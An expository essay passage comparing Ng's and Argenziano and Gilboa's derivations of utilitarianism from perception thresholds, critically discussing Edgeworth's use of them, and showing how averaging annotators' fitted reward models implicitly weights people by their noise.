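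The case of four people requires two such exchanges. The first raises Maya and Tom by one step each and lowers Priya and Sam by one. The second raises Maya and Priya and lowers Tom and Sam by the same amount. Neither exchange changes social welfare. Together they raise Maya by two steps, lower Sam by two, and leave Tom and Priya where they started. Social welfare depends only on the total number of steps, regardless of who gains or loses.

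### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same total without counting people. They give each person i a semiorder with utility uᵢ and threshold δᵢ. As in the series of coffee cups, the number of steps between two options is nearly fixed, which makes each person's utilities almost unique. Dividing each person's utility by δᵢ gives everyone a threshold of 1.

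Using the threshold as a unit makes comparisons between people possible, but it doesn't require society to treat everyone's steps as equal. To get that requirement, Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society also has a semiorder, with utility u₀ and threshold δ₀, and add an axiom called *Consistency*. Under this axiom, if two allocations differ only in what person i receives, society prefers the first to the second if and only if person i does.

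The "if" half says that society should respect a preference when nobody else is affected. The "only if" half says that society should be no more sensitive than the person concerned, so a change that Tom finds too small to matter is too small to matter to society as well. The proof needs both halves:

1. Social utility depends only on people's individual utilities, and it rises whenever one of them rises.
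2. Raise person i's utility by exactly δᵢ. This isn't enough for a preference, so by the "only if" half, social utility rises by at most δ₀.
3. Raise it by slightly more than δᵢ. Person i now has a preference, so by the "if" half, social utility rises by more than δ₀.
4. Because social utility has no sudden jumps, a rise of exactly δᵢ must raise it by exactly δ₀.
5. The same holds from any starting point, whatever everyone else has, so the steps add up.

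For any set of allocations that differ by whole steps for each person, this gives

u₀(x) = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) uᵢ(xᵢ)

where c is a constant. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their threshold. Without the "only if" half, society could give some people extra weight, or combine utilities in some way other than adding them.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), an earlier working paper, gives an example with two colleagues and one reserved parking space. Jim uses a wheelchair and Bob can walk. Suppose that whoever doesn't get the space has to travel 300 m, and that utility falls by 1 for every metre. Suppose also that Jim has a preference only when distances differ by more than 50 m, and Bob only when they differ by more than 150 m. With c = 0 and δ₀ = 1, social utility is −(Jim's distance)/50 − (Bob's distance)/150.

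| Who gets the space | Jim's distance | Bob's distance | Social utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim | 0 m | 300 m | −2 |
| Neither; both park halfway | 150 m | 150 m | −4 |
| Bob | 300 m | 0 m | −6 |

Adding up metres would give the same total in every row, but counting steps favours Jim, for whom the distance is six steps rather than two. Argenziano and Gilboa think the step count captures what people mean when they say the walk is harder for Jim.

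Within a step, the theorem requires social utility to rise when somebody's utility rises, but does not require it to be a sum.

### Where the two arguments differ

Ng calls the result "unweighted" utilitarianism, while Argenziano and Gilboa call theirs "weighted". In a later comparison of the two papers, Ng points out that this is only a difference in notation. If we measure everyone's utility in thresholds, the weights are all 1.

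The premises differ more. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's criterion counts people and so seems to assume the addition it is supposed to justify. They also find it deceptive that the criterion lets society take something from one person to benefit another as long as the loser doesn't notice. Their example is a scheme in which everybody gives one person a cent. Ng answers that the criterion doesn't support this scheme, because at least half of the people would have to gain noticeably. Ng adds that the sum in the 2019 theorem would also approve a transfer in which one person gains noticeably and another loses unnoticeably.

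A loss too small to notice can reduce the total without changing society's preference. Suppose Maya gains 1.2 steps and Tom loses 0.5. Ng's criterion counts this as an improvement. If Argenziano and Gilboa's sum also holds within steps, it rises by only 0.7, which is below society's own threshold, so society is indifferent. Under either theory, repeated losses reduce the total even if each is too small to notice. If a scheme takes a hundredth of a step from each of 1,000 people in every round, they lose a total of 1,000 steps after 100 rounds, as in Parfit's example of the torturers.

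Ng's main criticism is that Consistency suits only a simplified economy in which people care only about their own goods and there are no public goods, such as a park that everyone uses. If Bob minds seeing Jim struggle, a change to Jim's parking affects Bob as well. Ng suggests holding other people's *utilities* fixed instead of their goods. The proof still works, but a researcher can no longer apply the axiom just by observing what each person buys. Ng notes that even in the simplified economy, market data are usually too coarse to reveal thresholds, so measuring them may take experiments. Argenziano and Gilboa agreed that Ng's paper clarifies how the two results are related.

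### Giving more to people who notice more

Both theorems favour people with fine thresholds. Edgeworth welcomed this implication, concluding that people more capable of pleasure should have more means and more pleasure. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) describes how Edgeworth used it to defend the privileges of men and the upper classes, and extended the same reasoning to race. He also wanted to concentrate education on the people he considered most advanced. He conceded that some of his applications assumed differences in capacity that had not been established. He appealed to heredity to dismiss the objection that such differences come from education.

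Argenziano and Gilboa consider how education affects what people can perceive. They imagine dividing a superb bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur, who perceives many just-noticeable steps between the two wines, and a layperson, who perceives few. Maximizing the sum of these steps gives the connoisseur the better bottle, which seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur developed a fine palate by being able to afford good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the calculation should include the future, because the layperson can learn.

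Suppose there are two good bottles each evening. The connoisseur gets 10 steps of enjoyment from the first and 5 from the second. The layperson gets 2 steps from one bottle on the first evening and 8 on every later evening. Giving both bottles to the connoisseur produces 15 steps an evening. Giving them one each produces 12 on the first evening and 18 on every later evening, so the two totals are equal after two evenings and sharing is ahead from the third.

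Under this reply, a person's fair share depends on how quickly they learn and how long they have left to enjoy the result, so an old person with an untrained palate would still get the ordinary wine. The theorem favours whoever gets more steps from the thing being shared, and the parking example and the $100 transfer show that this is not always someone who is already well off. Edgeworth's conclusions about class, sex and race depended on beliefs about who would get more steps.

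### Changing a threshold without changing the stakes

Thresholds can also change for reasons that have little to do with welfare. Jastrow's judgments of pressure improved with practice, and most people's judgments get worse when they are tired. Edgeworth knew that the same increase in weight or temperature can feel different at different times or to different parts of the body. He answered, with some hesitation, that for pleasure only the feeling counts.

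Measuring instruments are harder to accommodate. Suppose Bob buys a watch that measures how far he walks, and now prefers any parking space that is more than 10 m closer. His threshold has fallen from 150 m to 10 m, so avoiding the 300 m walk is now worth 30 threshold steps to him and only six to Jim. Maximizing the sum therefore gives Bob the space, although the walk is no harder for him than before. A defender of the theorem could base Bob's threshold on how the walk feels instead of what the watch shows, but his choices would then no longer reveal it, and Argenziano and Gilboa's main claim is that choices are enough.

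People might also misreport their thresholds to gain influence. The 2016 paper argues that this is difficult, because people can pretend to be less sensitive than they are, which lowers their weight, but cannot pretend to notice differences they miss. This argument works when the experimenter knows the right answer, as in judging which of two objects is heavier, but less well for preferences. An annotator who never presses the tie button seems to have a threshold of zero, and therefore unlimited weight. The developer could detect this by repeating questions, since made-up preferences would often change, unless the annotator followed a simple rule such as always choosing the shorter answer.

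### Noticing and caring

Someone may notice many differences that they hardly care about. The theorem partly accounts for this because its threshold applies to preference rather than perception. According to the 2016 paper, the model gives two options similar utilities whether a person can't tell them apart or considers them equivalent. A musician who hears 30 differences between two pianos but likes them equally therefore contributes no steps to the total.

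The harder problem is that a person's threshold depends partly on how noisy their impressions are. Suppose two patients are in equally bad pain, and there is enough medicine for one. The first reliably prefers one level of pain to another when they differ by a tenth of the present pain. The second needs a difference of a fifth, because her impressions vary more from moment to moment. Counted in these steps, full relief is worth ten to the first patient and five to the second, so the first gets the medicine even though both are suffering equally by assumption. The parking example doesn't show whether the threshold or the stakes should matter, because the person with the finer threshold also had more at stake.

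Someone who agrees with Edgeworth could say that the patients can't be in equal pain if the number of steps differs. But that makes the unit equal across people by definition, and it leaves no reason to think that the second patient minds her pain less.

### The detection rate

A threshold also depends on the chosen detection rate. This choice doesn't affect the weights if everyone's psychometric function has the same shape. For example, with logistic noise and no lapses, moving from 75% to 90% doubles every threshold and leaves their ratios unchanged. With lapses, the ratios can change. The table compares a careful person with someone whose noise is 20% smaller but who presses the wrong button 5% of the time.

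| Detection rate | Careful person's threshold | Distracted person's threshold | Who gets more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Distracted |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.27 | Careful |
| 95% | 2.94 | none | Careful |

At 95%, no difference is large enough for the distracted person to meet the standard, so their weight falls to zero.

Argenziano and Gilboa suggest extending the sum to changes smaller than a step by using a series of semiorders, one for each detection rate from 50% to 100%. As the rate approaches 50%, the thresholds would shrink towards zero. They note that this would require Consistency at every rate, together with further axioms. It would also require the ratio between any two people's thresholds to be the same at every rate, because a single sum can't give the distracted person both more and less weight than the careful one. The extension therefore wouldn't work for a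 society that included the people in the table.

### What happens when developers average annotators

The same weights can enter preference data without anyone choosing them. Suppose annotator i values answers on some scale vᵢ that is comparable between people, and judges them with logistic noise of size sᵢ. Because the Bradley–Terry scale uses a person's own noise as its unit, a model fitted to this annotator's choices gives the reward rᵢ = vᵢ/sᵢ, apart from a constant. On the comparable scale, the person's 75% threshold is δᵢ = sᵢ ln 3. Averaging the fitted rewards of n annotators therefore gives

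(1/n) Σ rᵢ = (ln 3 / n) Σ vᵢ/δᵢ

This is Argenziano and Gilboa's sum multiplied by a constant. If a developer fits a separate model to each annotator and averages the results, people who discriminate more consistently between options get more weight. The developer is therefore using Edgeworth's unit.

Suppose that, on the comparable scale, Maya values the short egg answer 1 more than the long one and has noise of 0.5, while Tom values the long one 1.5 more and has noise of 1.5. Maya picks the short answer 88% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of 2 in units of her noise. Tom picks the long one 73% of the time, which gives a gap of 1 in the other direction, in units of his. The average of the fitted gaps is 0.5 in favour of the short answer, although the long one is better by 0.5 in total on the comparable scale. The developer can't discover this from the choices, because Maya and Tom would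 choose the same way if they had equal noise and Maya cared twice as much as Tom. Averaging the fitted gaps is correct only if everyone's noise is the same size on the comparable scale.

Most developers fit one model to everybody's votes instead. For weak preferences this gives nearly the same result, but it limits how much one very consistent person can contribute.

| Maya's gap for the short answer | Tom's gap for the short answer | Average of separate fits | One fit to all votes |
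|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 6 | −1 | 2.50 | 0.55 |

In the last row, Maya picks the short answer 99.8% of the time. If she picked it every time, her best-fitting gap would be infinite, and so would the average of the separate fits. Developers usually prevent this by penalising large scores, and her influence then depends on how strong the penalty is.

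Using ties to set the unit would produce yet another set of weights. Suppose two annotators have the same noise and the same gap of 1 between two answers, but one has a tie threshold of 1 and the other has a threshold of 2. If they had to choose and followed even slight preferences, both would pick the better answer 73% of the time. But the gap is 1 tie threshold for the first annotator and 0.5 for the second. The second would therefore get half as much weight for being less willing to report a preference, although both discriminate equally well.

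Neither theorem gives a developer much reason to accept such weights. Consistency applies to changes that affect one person at a time, but changing a chatbot that gives everyone the same answers affects all its users at once, as changing a public park does. The developer would therefore need Ng's version of the axiom.

Whether consistent annotators deserve more weight also depends on what they are judging. A lawyer who always picks the tenancy summary with the right notice period should count for more than someone who often misses the error. But when the question is which joke is funnier, a person who hesitates has as much claim as anyone else to a joke they enjoy. For questions of taste, the developer could rescale each annotator's scores to cover the same range, as some economists do with utilities. Maya's and Tom's scores would then cancel out exactly. But this too is an assumption about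 welfare, because it gives an annotator who hardly cares about any of the answers as much weight as one who cares a great deal.
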